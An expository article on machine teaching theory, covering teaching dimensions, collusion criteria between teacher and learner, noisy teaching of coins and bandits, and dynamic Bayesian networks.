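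Extra information can do harm, even when it is true. For example, among the thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, c₇ labels 7 and above positive. Its teaching set consists of "6 is negative" and "7 is positive". Neither example occurs in the teaching set for any other threshold, so either one is enough to teach c₇ under the STD. In the same way, "9 is positive" is enough to teach c₉. If the teacher shows that 6 is negative and a bystander truthfully adds that 9 is positive, the learner cannot choose between c₇ and c₉, because both agree with both examples.

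Oddly, removing concepts from a class can also raise its STD. One example is the class of all five singletons and ten pairs formed from five instances. The teacher conveys a pair with its two positive instances, and a singleton by showing that the other four instances are negative. Any three of those four negative examples also belong to the lesson for another singleton, so no lesson gets shorter and the STD is 4. Adding the empty concept lowers the STD to 2, because the original lesson for a singleton must now include its positive instance, and that instance together with any one negative example occurs in no other lesson.

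Zilles and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that a cooperative teacher picks examples that separate the target from the concepts most similar to it, and that a learner can recognise such examples only if those concepts are in the class.

### When a lesson becomes a code

A learner that draws conclusions from the choice of examples comes close to using a code, such as one where the fifth instance stands for the fifth concept. Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed the standard test for such collusion in 1996. The teacher may use only correctly labelled examples, and the learner must still identify the target if someone adds more correctly labelled examples.

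The numbering code fails this test. If the teacher shows the fifth instance and someone adds the seventh, the learner can't tell whether the fifth or the seventh concept is the target, if both agree with the labels. A classical teaching set passes, because only one concept is consistent with it and no correct example can rule that concept out. The STD also fails, as the bystander's "9 is positive" shows. Zilles and colleagues gave the same counterexample with thresholds over three instances.

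They argue that the Goldman–Mathias criterion is too strict for settings in which the learner can assume that nearly every example was chosen for a reason. Their definition forbids teacher and learner from exploiting the way they list the concepts and instances. If the concepts or instances are renumbered, or the two labels on an instance are swapped, the lessons must change only in the corresponding way. This excludes the numbering code but allows the STD, because teacher and learner can both work out the STD's lessons from a general rule without any agreement about a particular class.

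Another of their classes shows how much the two standards differ. It contains all 2ᵘ labellings of u instances, and each labelling has a twin that also labels one additional instance positive. Every other concept labels that instance negative. Under the STD, the teacher conveys the twin by showing the additional instance as positive, and the original labelling by showing it as negative. For u = 10, this negative example agrees with 2,047 of the 2,048 concepts, yet the learner settles on one. Nearly all the information is in the teacher's choice of instance, as it would be in a code, except that the teacher and learner didn't have to agree on the code beforehand.

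### Teaching the easiest concepts first

Recursive teaching, also from Zilles and colleagues, shortens lessons without violating the Goldman–Mathias criterion. Teacher and learner order the concepts from easiest to hardest to teach, and the lesson for each concept only has to distinguish it from later ones. The *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) is the length of the longest lesson under the best order. Repeatedly choosing the remaining concept that is easiest to teach produces such an order.

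For the thresholds, the order can run from c₁ to c₁₁. Only c₁ labels 1 positive, so that example teaches it. Once c₁ is removed, "2 is positive" teaches c₂. Similarly, "7 is positive" teaches c₇, because the other concepts that fit it, c₁ through c₆, come earlier in the order. The last concept, c₁₁, needs no examples, and each of the others needs one, so the RTD is 1.

The learner picks the last concept in the order that agrees with every example it has seen. If a bystander adds "9 is positive" to the lesson for c₇, the answer is still c₇, since the original example rules out every later concept. The same argument works for any class, because the lesson for a concept rules out every later one and correct examples can't rule out the concept itself.

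Ordering monotone conjunctions from shortest to longest also gives an RTD of 1. Of the four conjunctions that fit the positive example 01001, the learner picks the longest, "v₂ and v₅". The simple learner that starts by assuming every variable is relevant makes the same guess.

*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) lists several other classes with short lessons. General conjunctions have an RTD of 2. Boxes on a grid also have an RTD of 2 in any number of dimensions, whereas their TD is 2 + 2d in d dimensions. Two opposite corners are enough to teach a box if larger boxes come first, because every other box that contains both corners is larger. A monotone DNF formula with k terms needs at most k examples, so the ten-term formula that took up to 30 under the classical definition takes at most ten.

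Unlike the STD, the RTD can never rise when the class loses concepts. Doliwa and colleagues express it as

RTD(C) = max over C′ ⊆ C of min over c in C′ of TD(c, C′),

where TD(c, C′) is the size of the smallest teaching set for c within the subclass C′. If every concept in some subclass needs at least k examples, then whichever of them comes first in the order will need k. For the five singletons and ten pairs, the teacher starts with the pairs and the RTD is 2, half the STD. The class of twins goes the other way. Its STD is 1, but it contains all labellings of u instances, none of which has a teaching set smaller than u within that subclass, so its RTD is u.

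### The shortest lessons without collusion

An order is sufficient to prevent collusion in the Goldman–Mathias sense, but it isn't necessary. The criterion requires only that no two concepts *clash*, meaning that each one's lesson also fits the other. If c and c′ clash, their combined lessons fit both concepts, and the learner can't return both. If no two concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose lesson is among them, and it will find only one.

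The *non-clashing teaching dimension* (NCTD), which David Kirkpatrick, Hans Simon and Sandra Zilles introduced in 2019, is the length of the longest lesson in the best assignment without clashes. An assignment has no clashes if, for any two concepts, at least one of their lessons includes an instance on which the concepts disagree (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*). Any order that satisfies the definition of the RTD gives lessons that meet this condition, so the NCTD is never larger than the RTD.

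It can be smaller, even for the class of all four labellings of two instances:

| Concept | x₁ | x₂ | Lesson | Other concept that fits the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | + | x₁ is positive | b |
| b | + | − | x₂ is negative | c |
| c | − | − | x₁ is negative | d |
| d | − | + | x₂ is positive | a |

The lesson for a fits b, but the lesson for b doesn't fit a, so the two don't clash. The same is true of each concept and the next one around the circle, and the NCTD is 1. The RTD is 2 because it requires teaching the concepts in an order, and whichever concept comes first needs both examples to distinguish it from the other three.

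The circle could also run the other way, so that "x₂ is positive" teaches a and "x₁ is positive" teaches b. The class gives no reason to prefer either direction, so the teacher and learner have to agree on one in advance. In 2011, Zilles and colleagues wanted to exclude this kind of agreement, although it passes the Goldman–Mathias test.

There is a limit to how much any such agreement can shorten lessons. If two concepts differ on only one instance, that instance must appear in at least one of their lessons. The class of all labellings of n instances has 2ⁿ concepts and n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs, so its lessons must contain at least n/2 examples on average. Knowing about the teacher can reduce a lesson from n examples to one for monotone conjunctions, but for a class that contains every possible labelling, it can't reduce the average lesson length by more than half without collusion.

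| Class | VC dimension | TD | STD | RTD | NCTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n singletons and the empty concept | 1 | n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monotone conjunctions of n variables | n | n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singletons and pairs from five instances | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All labellings of two instances | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### Learners with preferences

An order of concepts amounts to a preference. In *preference-based teaching*, the subject of the 2017 paper by Gao, Ries and colleagues, the learner picks the concept it prefers most among those that fit the examples, and a teacher who knows its preferences can use them to choose examples. This also applies to infinite classes. The intervals [0, a] have an infinite TD, but a learner that prefers shorter intervals can learn any of them from one example, the positive instance a.

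*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) also covers lessons in which examples arrive one at a time, so the learner's preferences can depend on its current guess. For example, a learner of thresholds might move to the nearest threshold that fits the example. If its current guess is c₃ and the target is c₇, the teacher shows that 6 is negative. If its guess is c₉, the teacher shows that 7 is positive. One example is enough in either case, but the teacher has to know the learner's current guess to choose it.

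### Teaching and the VC dimension

Doliwa and colleagues found that the RTD is much more closely related to the VC dimension d than the TD is. The RTD is 1 when d is 1. It is at most d for every *intersection-closed* class, meaning that the set of instances on which two concepts are both positive is itself a concept in the class, as it is for boxes. For *maximum* classes, which have as many concepts as their VC dimension and number of instances allow, the RTD equals d.

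But the RTD can exceed d. Manfred Warmuth found the smallest class where this happens, which has ten concepts over five instances. With the instances arranged in a circle, five of the concepts each label only two neighbours positive, and the other five each label two neighbours and the instance opposite them positive. Any two instances take all four combinations of labels, so d is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because three instances in a row are never all positive, and any other three are never all negative. But each combination of labels on two instances fits at least two of the ten concepts, so no concept has a teaching set of two examples, and the RTD is 3.

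Combining m independent copies of this class gives a VC dimension of 2m and an RTD of 3m, so no general bound on the RTD can be lower than 1.5d. Simon and Zilles conjectured in 2015 that the RTD is at most a constant times d, and Lunjia Hu and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is at most of order d². The 2015 conjecture is equivalent to the one about easiest concepts that Compton and colleagues examined, since the easiest concept in the worst subclass determines the RTD. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) supports the conjecture by proving a bound of 2d + 2 for a class made up of certain ways to split a graph in two.

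The NCTD might never exceed d. Warmuth's class is not a counterexample, because two examples per concept are enough to avoid clashes. There are ten pairs of instances, and the teacher can teach each concept with a different pair of its positive instances. Any two concepts share at most two positive instances, so they could clash only if their lessons were the same pair.

*Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2026) treated the general question as open in February 2026, as did Khazaliya and Kuske in October. Khazaliya and Kuske settled it for one family of classes, built from planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), in which each concept consists of a vertex and its neighbours. They proved that two examples per concept are always enough, down from the previous bound of five, and that this does not exceed the VC dimension. Deciding whether one example per concept is enough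 is NP-hard.

Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, had announced a proof for all finite classes in April. Their method looks for a set of d labelled examples that fits only one of the remaining concepts, makes it the lesson for that concept, removes the concept and repeats. Their Lemma 2 states that such a set always exists. If it did, the procedure would order the concepts so that each had a lesson of length d, and the RTD would never exceed d. Warmuth's class is a counterexample to the lemma because every labelled pair fits at least two concepts, so the procedure fails at the first step. The proof is therefore invalid, though the conjecture may still be true.

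### Compressing a sample

A related problem starts with a set of labelled examples instead of a target. A *sample compression scheme* keeps a few of these examples and must reconstruct from them a rule that correctly labels every example in the original set. For rectangles in the plane, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples are enough, because the smallest rectangle around these four contains every positive example and no negative one.

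Teaching and sample compression both require a few chosen examples to identify a rule. Doliwa and colleagues showed that, for maximum classes, lessons from the RTD can serve as compressed samples and vice versa. The condition that lessons must not clash also comes from work on compression, by Dima Kuzmin and Warmuth in 2007. But a teacher can use any instance, while a compression scheme can keep only examples from the sample.

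Researchers have conjectured since the 1990s that a class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps on the order of d examples. For three decades, nobody could prove any bound that depended only on d, and the one that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff then found was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that order d² log² d examples and order d log² d additional bits are enough. An AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without hints for about $344. Cogentic's first version of the proof gave a bound of roughly d¹⁶, which it improved in several steps.

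The new scheme uses most of the examples it keeps without their labels. These examples divide the class into groups of concepts that label them all the same way, and the first concept in each group, in a fixed order, represents the group. The remaining examples determine each representative's weight in a vote, which produces the reconstructed rule. That rule need not belong to the class, and the scheme can send extra bits, so the theorem doesn't give a bound on the RTD or the NCTD.

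## What changes when the labels are noisy?

An exact label can eliminate a concept for good, but a noisy one usually can't, because nearly any outcome can occur under nearly any hypothesis. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time both produce heads and tails, so no single flip rules out either. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.8. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, these odds take about 150 flips on average to reach 20 to 1. For a 55% coin they take about 600, because halving the difference between two coins roughly quadruples the number of flips needed to tell them apart.

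### Concepts that assign probabilities

Walsh and Goschin adapted the teaching dimension to noisy labels. A *stochastic concept* gives each instance a probability distribution over labels instead of a single label. A coin is the simplest case, with one instance (the flip) and two labels. A lesson is now a multiset instead of a set, because the same instance may appear many times with different labels.

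The teacher chooses the instances but not the labels, which the target produces at random. The teacher sees each label before choosing the next instance, and decides when to stop. The learner then receives the collected examples but not their order.

A *distribution-consistent learner* predicts a distribution for each instance, and with probability at least 1 − δ its prediction is within ε of the frequencies in the collection. The distance here is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. For coins, this is the difference between their chances of heads, so a 60% coin and a 55% coin are 0.05 apart.

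A *teaching collection* brings every distribution-consistent learner within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The *noisy teaching dimension* (NTD) is the size of the smallest teaching collection for the hardest concept in the class.

The *noisy subset teaching dimension* (NSTD) adds the mutual reasoning of the STD, so the learner also treats the teacher's decision to stop as evidence. The teacher and learner start from the NTD lessons and look for shorter ones that can replace them. Walsh and Goschin require a shorter lesson to be a *consistent subcollection* of a full one. Each example in the shorter lesson must correspond to an example in the full lesson, and both lessons must represent the same range of distributions with the same probabilities.

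### Teaching a coin to any consistent learner

Suppose the target is a coin's chance of heads, p. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of m flips differs from p by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

H(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Walsh and Goschin proved that the right strategy under the NTD is to flip the coin H(ε, δ) times and then stop. With δ = 0.05, that is 185 flips for ε = 0.1 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01.

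A learner flipping the coin on its own would need the same number of flips, so the teacher doesn't help. With conjunctions, the teacher could pick the few instances that mattered, but a coin has only one instance, and the teacher can't choose how it lands. The teacher can see when the average is right but can't end the lesson then, because the lesson has to work for every consistent learner. Some of these learners make no predictions until they have H(ε, δ) flips, so a shorter lesson would teach them nothing.

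Hoeffding's bound somewhat overestimates the number of flips needed. For a fair coin at ε = 0.01, the normal approximation gives about 9,600 flips, roughly half as many as the bound. But the number still grows like 1/ε², because the typical error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips.

The definitions also allow an error of 2ε rather than ε, because a distribution-consistent learner may predict a value ε away from the observed average, which may itself be ε away from p. The theorem applies to a learner that reports the average. Extending it to other distribution-consistent learners requires halving both tolerances, which takes four times as many flips but doesn't change how the number of flips grows as ε shrinks.

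### Stopping when the average is right

Under the NSTD, the teacher stops once the observed average is within ε/2 of p or after H(ε, δ) flips, whichever comes first. A learner that receives fewer than H(ε, δ) flips can therefore conclude that p lies within ε/2 of the average, a range Walsh and Goschin call the *instantaneous region*. The learner may choose any value in this region, and its error will be at most ε.

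Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ε = 0.1, and the teacher stops when the fraction of heads is between 0.55 and 0.65. No fraction with a denominator below five lies in that range, so the teacher can stop after five flips at the earliest, if three are heads. This happens about 35% of the time. Nearly all the precision then comes from the fact that the teacher stopped, because for five flips alone, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 allows an error of 0.61 either way.

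The worst case doesn't improve, because an unlucky run of flips can still last until the limit. The expected length does improve, from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, by Walsh and Goschin's third theorem. They also simulated the lesson 1,000 times with δ = 0.05 for decreasing values of ε. The NTD lesson grew quadratically in 1/ε, as the formula requires, while the average NSTD lesson grew linearly. They don't report the coin's bias, although it matters.

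### The first-passage proof

The proof analyzes the average using a random walk. Let D be the number of heads so far minus the number expected. After t flips, D is the sum of t independent steps with mean zero. The average is within ε of p exactly when D is between −εt and εt, and the lesson ends the first time this happens. D is typically at a distance of order √t from zero, while the interval widens in proportion to t.

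Walsh and Goschin proved the result for samples from a normal distribution with variance 1 instead of coin flips, reasoning that continuous first-passage times approximate discrete ones well. They then replaced the walk with Brownian motion, its continuous counterpart. If the walk starts above the interval, the upper edge has to catch up with it. The time that Brownian motion with drift ε takes to cover a distance α follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean α/ε, so the expected time is 1/ε when α = 1. The same argument applies to the lower edge if the walk starts below the interval.

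The argument treats the two edges separately. This is safe for Brownian motion, because a continuous path can't get from above the interval to below it without passing through it. But a walk with steps of about 1 can jump over the interval, which is only 2εt wide after t steps. When ε = 0.01, for example, the interval is 0.2 wide after ten steps. After such a jump from above, the walk has crossed the upper edge but is below the lower one, so the lesson continues.

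### Does order 1/ε survive?

The check below is a new calculation, not taken from a published source. It uses Walsh and Goschin's rule for coins, which stops when the average is within ε/2 of p.

For a fair coin, the expected length is still of order 1/ε. D moves by one half at each flip, so it can't change sign without landing on zero, where the average is exactly right. Half of all lessons end after two flips. The chance that the walk hasn't yet returned to zero after t flips falls like t^(−1/2), and by about t = 1/ε² the interval is as wide as the distance the walk typically covers. Summing t^(−1/2) up to 1/ε² gives a total of order 1/ε. *Wald's equality* gives a more precise figure, because it implies that the expected time to cover a distance is roughly that distance divided by the average speed. *Variable Length Coding over the Two-User Multiple-Access Channel* (2011) also applies it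 to a random walk with drift. After the first flip, the walk is half a head away from zero, and each edge moves by ε/2 per flip, so the lesson lasts about 1/ε more flips on average. For ε = 0.01, the expected length is therefore a little over 100 flips, compared with 18,445 under the NTD.

When a coin has a 50.55% chance of heads and ε = 0.01, the lesson can end only when the average falls between 0.5005 and 0.5105, which excludes one half. The first fraction in that range is 25/49, so the lesson takes at least 49 flips. By then, the number of heads typically differs from half the number of flips by almost three. The gap to the allowed range closes by only 0.005 heads per flip on average, so closing it takes hundreds of flips. The expected length of the lesson is more than 500 flips. The same pattern holds for every small ε if the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.55ε. The lesson takes at least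 about 1/(2ε) flips, the gap is then of order ε^(−1/2), and closing it takes order ε^(−3/2) flips.

No coin does worse than that order. After 1/ε flips, the interval is at least 1 wide, so a single flip can't carry the walk across it. The walk is then at most ½ε^(−1/2) from the centre on average, and an edge moving at ε/2 needs at most ε^(−3/2) flips to cover this distance. The last flip can overshoot the edge, which adds at most 2/ε. The expected length is therefore at most

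ε^(−3/2) + 3/ε + 1,

or about 1,300 flips for ε = 0.01.

Normal noise, the case the theorem covers, lies in between. *Recurrence rates and hitting-time distributions for random walks on the line* (Pène, Saussol and Zweimüller, 2013) showed that such a walk takes on the order of 1/h² steps to return to within a small distance h of its starting point. Here h grows as εt, where t is the number of steps, so the walk is first likely to land in the interval when t is about 1/(εt)², or about ε^(−2/3). The walk is then about ε^(−1/3) away, and an edge moving at speed ε needs about ε^(−4/3) steps to reach it. This is a scaling argument and not a full proof, but it locates the error in the theorem.

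| Lesson | Growth as ε shrinks | Flips for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| NTD, any coin | 1/ε² | 18,445 |
| NSTD, fair coin | 1/ε | a little over 100 on average |
| NSTD, chance of heads 0.5 + 0.55ε | ε^(−3/2) | more than 500 on average |
| NSTD, upper bound for every coin | ε^(−3/2) | about 1,300 on average |

If the coin is fixed and its bias is a simple fraction such as 0.6, the average can equal the bias exactly, and the order 1/ε bound holds once ε is small enough. The bound fails for the hardest coin, which is the case a teaching dimension normally measures. The theorem's practical conclusion is still right, since even the hardest coin takes less than a tenth as many flips as under the NTD.

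### Is stopping a code?

A teacher could convey the bias without using the outcomes. For ε = 0.01, the teacher and learner could divide the possible biases into 50 intervals of width 0.02 and agree that k flips stand for the kth interval. The learner would count the flips and answer with the middle of that interval. This method never fails and takes at most 50 flips, or 1/(2ε). That is shorter than the average NSTD lesson for a fair coin, so a short lesson is not evidence that the learner has learned from the flips.

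The NSTD's stopping rule uses the flips, which supply a candidate for the bias, and the stop confirms that candidate. Statisticians call a stopping rule that adds information in this way *informative*. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, splits the probability of an experiment's outcome into two factors, one for the process that produces the data and one for the process that decides when to stop. The stopping rule is *noninformative* if the second factor doesn't depend on the unknown quantity and the other parameters of the stopping process carry no information about it either.

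Fletcher's example is a biologist who catches fruit flies to estimate the share with white eyes. Stopping after 12 flies and stopping after the third red-eyed fly are both noninformative, since neither requires knowing the true share. Statisticians dispute whether such rules should affect how anyone interprets the data. That dispute doesn't apply to the NSTD rule, because the rule depends on p directly. Its second factor is zero for every bias more than ε/2 from the average, so a learner that knows the rule must take it into account. A learner that wrongly assumes the rule will be badly overconfident. If someone flips a coin twice, gets one head and stops only because they are called away, this learner concludes that the coin is within half a percentage point of fair.

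The flip-count code fails the standard of Zilles and colleagues, which forbids codes that depend on names or order. If heads and tails swap names, a 13% coin becomes an 87% coin, and the code needs a different number of flips for the same coin. Under the NSTD, the lesson is still the same flips, with the names swapped.

The Goldman–Mathias criterion for collusion is stricter, since it requires that correct extra examples not change the learner's conclusion. A single extra flip is enough to make the NSTD fail it. Suppose the lesson for the 60% coin consists of three heads and two tails, with ε = 0.1, and someone adds a sixth, genuine flip. If it is a head, the average rises to 0.667 and the learner looks between 0.617 and 0.717. If it is a tail, the average falls to 0.5 and the learner looks between 0.45 and 0.55. Both ranges exclude 0.6. By contrast, one more flip would move the average of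 an NTD lesson of 18,445 flips by less than 0.0001.

However, no method of teaching coins can literally meet this criterion. Any coin whose chance of heads is strictly between 0 and 1 can produce every sequence of heads and tails, so the lessons for any two such coins clash.

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2022), in *Non-Cheating Teaching Revisited*, argue that the criterion is too strict for probabilistic evidence in general. They describe four coins that land heads 80%, 50%, 40% and 20% of the time, and a learner that picks the coin under which the observed outcomes are most probable. After one tail, the learner picks the 20% coin. Adding a head makes it switch to the fair coin, and adding another tail makes it switch to the 40% coin. The evidence justifies both changes. Three outcomes are enough to teach any of the four coins, but only because the teacher in this model selects the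 outcomes, whereas Walsh and Goschin's teacher cannot.

Ferri and his co-authors propose replacing the old criterion with one that lets teacher and learner share any probabilities that reflect what they actually believe about the world. If both know that a coin lands heads 73% of the time, they may use this fact, but pretending the coin has a different bias to make it easier to identify is cheating. By this standard the NSTD is acceptable, provided that the teacher's stopping rule counts as a shared fact. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2023) studies learners that combine such probabilities with prior beliefs about which concept is likely. It proves that, with the most favourable probabilities, learners without the prior beliefs need at most one additional example.

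### A teacher who is wrong about the coin

So far, the labels have been noisy, but the teacher has known exactly how they vary, and enough samples average the noise out. A teacher with a mistaken belief is a different problem, and the NSTD is much more vulnerable to it than the NTD.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the teacher believes it is fair and sets ε = 0.01. The teacher stops as soon as the average is close to one half. This happens after two flips with probability 0.48, and at some point in the lesson with probability about 0.8. The learner then concludes that the coin is fair. In the remaining fifth of lessons, the teacher reaches the limit of 18,445 flips, and the learner gets roughly the right answer from the average. Under the NTD, the teacher's mistake would do no harm, because the lesson does not depend on what the teacher believes.

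The teacher also has to learn the coin's bias, p. If it can only do so by flipping the coin, finding p to within 0.01 takes about as many flips as the learner would have needed under the NTD. The teacher then saves effort overall only if it teaches several learners, or if flips take more effort during the lesson than beforehand.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, asked which mistakes a teacher can make and still teach well. The labels in their model are correct, but the learner doesn't fully trust them. It keeps a score for each hypothesis, and each time an example contradicts a hypothesis, it multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. At η = 1, one contradiction eliminates a hypothesis,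 as in the classical theory. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error below ε.

If each of the teacher's estimates of the learner's initial scores is within 50% of the true score, the learner's error is at most three times the intended ε. No such bound holds for mistakes about the learning rate. For any fixed size of mistake, Devidze and colleagues constructed problems in which the learner's error is at least one half.

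For example, suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the teacher wants to reduce a wrong hypothesis to a thousandth of its initial score, using examples that all contradict it. Each example halves the score, so this takes ten examples. A teacher who believes the rate is 0.9 expects each example to remove nine tenths of the score and stops after three, when an eighth of the initial score remains. A teacher who believes the rate is 0.1 uses 66 examples, 56 more than needed.

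Devidze and colleagues tested the theory on telling moths from butterflies, with 160 labelled images, 67 hypotheses and a model learner whose true learning rate was 0.5. The teacher did well even with poor estimates of the initial scores, labels for only half the images, or a distorted version of the features that the learner used. Their theorems for limited labels and distorted features require the data to be reasonably regular, and the images met that condition. As predicted, assuming the wrong learning rate led to high error or very long lessons. A wrong rate affects both which examples the teacher chooses and when it stops, and they found that stopping at the wrong time was the main cause of these failures. They propose measuring the learner's progress during the lesson instead of predicting it.

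Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, studied a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule under a normal distribution. Even for this simple learner, teaching became significantly worse when the teacher did not know the learning process. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, considered a teacher who knows neither the learner's algorithm nor its hypotheses and has to interact with the learner. In their setting, the target may not be among the learner's hypotheses, in which case the teacher can only aim for the best one available.

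The teacher may also know the target only approximately. In *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), the teacher repeatedly improves its initial hypothesis while teaching a learner that asks for labels. Under the paper's assumptions, this lowers the bounds on the learner's error and on the number of labels it needs.

### Errors in the learner's own checks

Noise can also arise inside the learner. Telle and colleagues study error-prone learners, which receive correct labels but sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a hypothesis. For instance, a person shown 27 as a number ending in 7 may wrongly think it also fits "prime numbers". Telle and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the probability of each error, which depends on both the hypothesis and the example.

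A learner that discards every hypothesis that seems to fail a check will eventually discard the right one. A *prudent* learner counts how many examples each hypothesis seems to fit and picks one with the highest count. Suppose there are two examples, and two hypotheses disagree on both. The learner misjudges whether a hypothesis fits the first example 10% of the time, and the second 20% of the time. The first example alone singles out the target with probability 0.81, and the second with probability 0.64. With both, the prudent learner succeeds with probability 0.89. The learner that discards hypotheses keeps the target through both checks with probability only 0.72, and each further example lowers that probability.

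Telle and colleagues proved that extra examples never reduce the prudent learner's chance of success if the error rate is below one half and is the same for every hypothesis. Repetition therefore helps against errors in checking, as it does against coin-flip noise. The teacher can also reduce checking errors by choosing examples that are easy to check, which isn't possible with coin-flip noise.

The researchers tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The five hypotheses were that a number is a multiple of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. They first measured how often the model was wrong about whether a given number up to 1,000 was a multiple of a given prime, asking 20 times for each pair. They then used single numbers as lessons, asking the model 100 times which of the five primes divided the number. When they chose numbers on which the model had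 made few errors in the first step, it gave the wrong prime in fewer than 10% of its answers, and often in none. When they chose numbers without regard to those errors, it was often wrong more than 50% of the time, and sometimes 100%.

The connection was weaker for lessons of two numbers, where the model had to find the prime that divided one but not the other. A number could also be an easy lesson even if the model made many errors in checking it. For instance, the model often misjudged whether 735 was a multiple of 7, but it could still answer 5 without considering 7. Stronger models make almost no errors on such small numbers, so testing the theory on those models would require harder checks.

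## How many samples do bandits and dynamic Bayesian networks need?

A *k-armed bandit* is a row of k slot machines, or arms. Each pull of an arm pays a random amount between 0 and 1, and each arm has its own average payout. In the version that Walsh and Goschin study, the teacher must convey all k averages to within ε, because the learner has to predict the result of any action. A learner that only had to play well would need much less. If it knew that exactly one arm was best, for example, the teacher could point out that arm by pulling it once.

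An arm that pays either 0 or 1 is a coin, so teaching it under the NTD takes H(ε, δ) pulls. The same number works for any payouts between 0 and 1, because Hoeffding's inequality covers them too. With k arms there are k ways to fail, so the teacher allows each arm a failure probability of only δ/k, which keeps the total at or below δ. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, used the same division for learners that must either predict accurately or admit that they don't know. Each arm then needs ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) pulls, and the whole bandit needs

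k ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

The teacher doesn't have to divide ε in the same way, because the learner predicts one arm at a time and an error about one arm doesn't worsen its prediction for another.

For k = 10, ε = 1/45 and δ = 0.05, the factor 1/(2ε²) is 1,012.5 and ln(2k/δ) is about 5.99. Their product gives 6,067 pulls per arm, or about 60,700 in total. A single arm would take 3,735 pulls. The total for ten arms is about 16 times that, more than ten times, because each arm has a smaller share of δ.

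The teacher in this model chooses the arm, and the reward is random. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018), the learner chooses the arm instead and the teacher supplies the response, so the teacher can influence what the learner asks next. In one example, the teacher switches some of the labels it gives to a learner that is trying to find a classification boundary, and the learner then asks about more representative points.

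### Stopping early on each arm

Under the NSTD, the teacher applies the stopping rule for coins to each arm separately, pulling each at most H(ε, δ/k) times. Walsh and Goschin say this reduces the expected number of pulls of each arm by a factor of 1/ε compared with the NTD, which follows from their theorem about coins. As with a single coin, that factor is correct for a fair arm but too large for the hardest arms, where it is only of order 1/√ε.

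With ε = 1/45, the calculation for fair coins gives about 50 pulls per arm, so ten fair arms take about 500 pulls on average instead of 60,700. The upper bound that holds for every coin gives about 440 pulls per arm, or 4,400 for ten, still far below 60,700. The average per arm barely depends on the number of arms, k, because k only affects the limit, which most lessons never reach. Under the NTD, each additional arm slightly lengthens the lesson for all the others.

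### One arm at a time or all at once

Walsh and Goschin analyse a case that ordinary bandits don't allow, in which the teacher pulls all k arms at once and shows every payout. They include it because the networks below behave in a similar way. Under the NTD, parallel pulls shorten the lesson by a factor of k, so the ten arms need only 6,067 joint pulls.

Early stopping works less well when the teacher pulls arms in parallel. The teacher has to stop all the arms together, so all the averages must be accurate at once. A joint pull that improves one average can make an already accurate one worse. Walsh and Goschin call this "unlearning" an arm.

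With ten fair arms, the probability that all ten averages are exactly one half after two joint pulls is 1 in 1,024. If the teacher then pulled again, every average would move to one third or two thirds. After 2,025 pulls, each average is within ε/2 of one half with probability 0.68, but the chance that all ten are is only about 2%, and it is still only about 42% at the limit of 6,067 pulls. Teaching the arms in parallel therefore typically takes thousands of pulls, while teaching them one after another takes about 500.

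With many arms, the joint lesson becomes the shorter one. The number of pulls for individual lessons grows in proportion to k, while the upper limit for the joint lesson grows only with ln k. For 300 fair arms, the individual lessons take about 15,000 pulls on average, and the joint lesson takes at most about 9,500.

Walsh and Goschin simulated these strategies 1,000 times for up to 300 arms, with ε = 1/45 and δ = 0.05, and found the same pattern. Individual NSTD lessons were shorter than parallel ones when there were few arms, but parallel lessons were much shorter when there were many, despite the unlearning. Individual NTD lessons quickly became far longer than the others.

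### Networks of factors

A *dynamic Bayesian network*, or DBN, describes a state as a list of n *factors* and gives a separate rule for how each one changes. A factor's next value may be random, and it depends only on the current values of a few factors, called its *parents*. In the binary case, every factor is a bit.

This structure greatly reduces the number of probabilities to learn. Twenty bits have more than a million possible states, and a full transition table would need a probability for every pair of current and next states. If each bit has one parent, the network has only 40 probabilities, two for each bit. With q parents per bit, each bit has 2^q combinations of parent values, or *conditions*, so a network of n bits has n · 2^q probabilities.

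In a system of three bits, the first copies the third, the second copies the first, and the third becomes the opposite of the second. From 000, the next state is 001, and from 111 it is 110. The learner knows which bit is the parent of which, but not whether a bit copies its parent, reverses it or ignores it. These two examples are enough to identify every bit's rule, because they show its next value for both values of its parent. Any input and its complement would work, such as 010 and 101, and two examples are also enough for a thousand bits.

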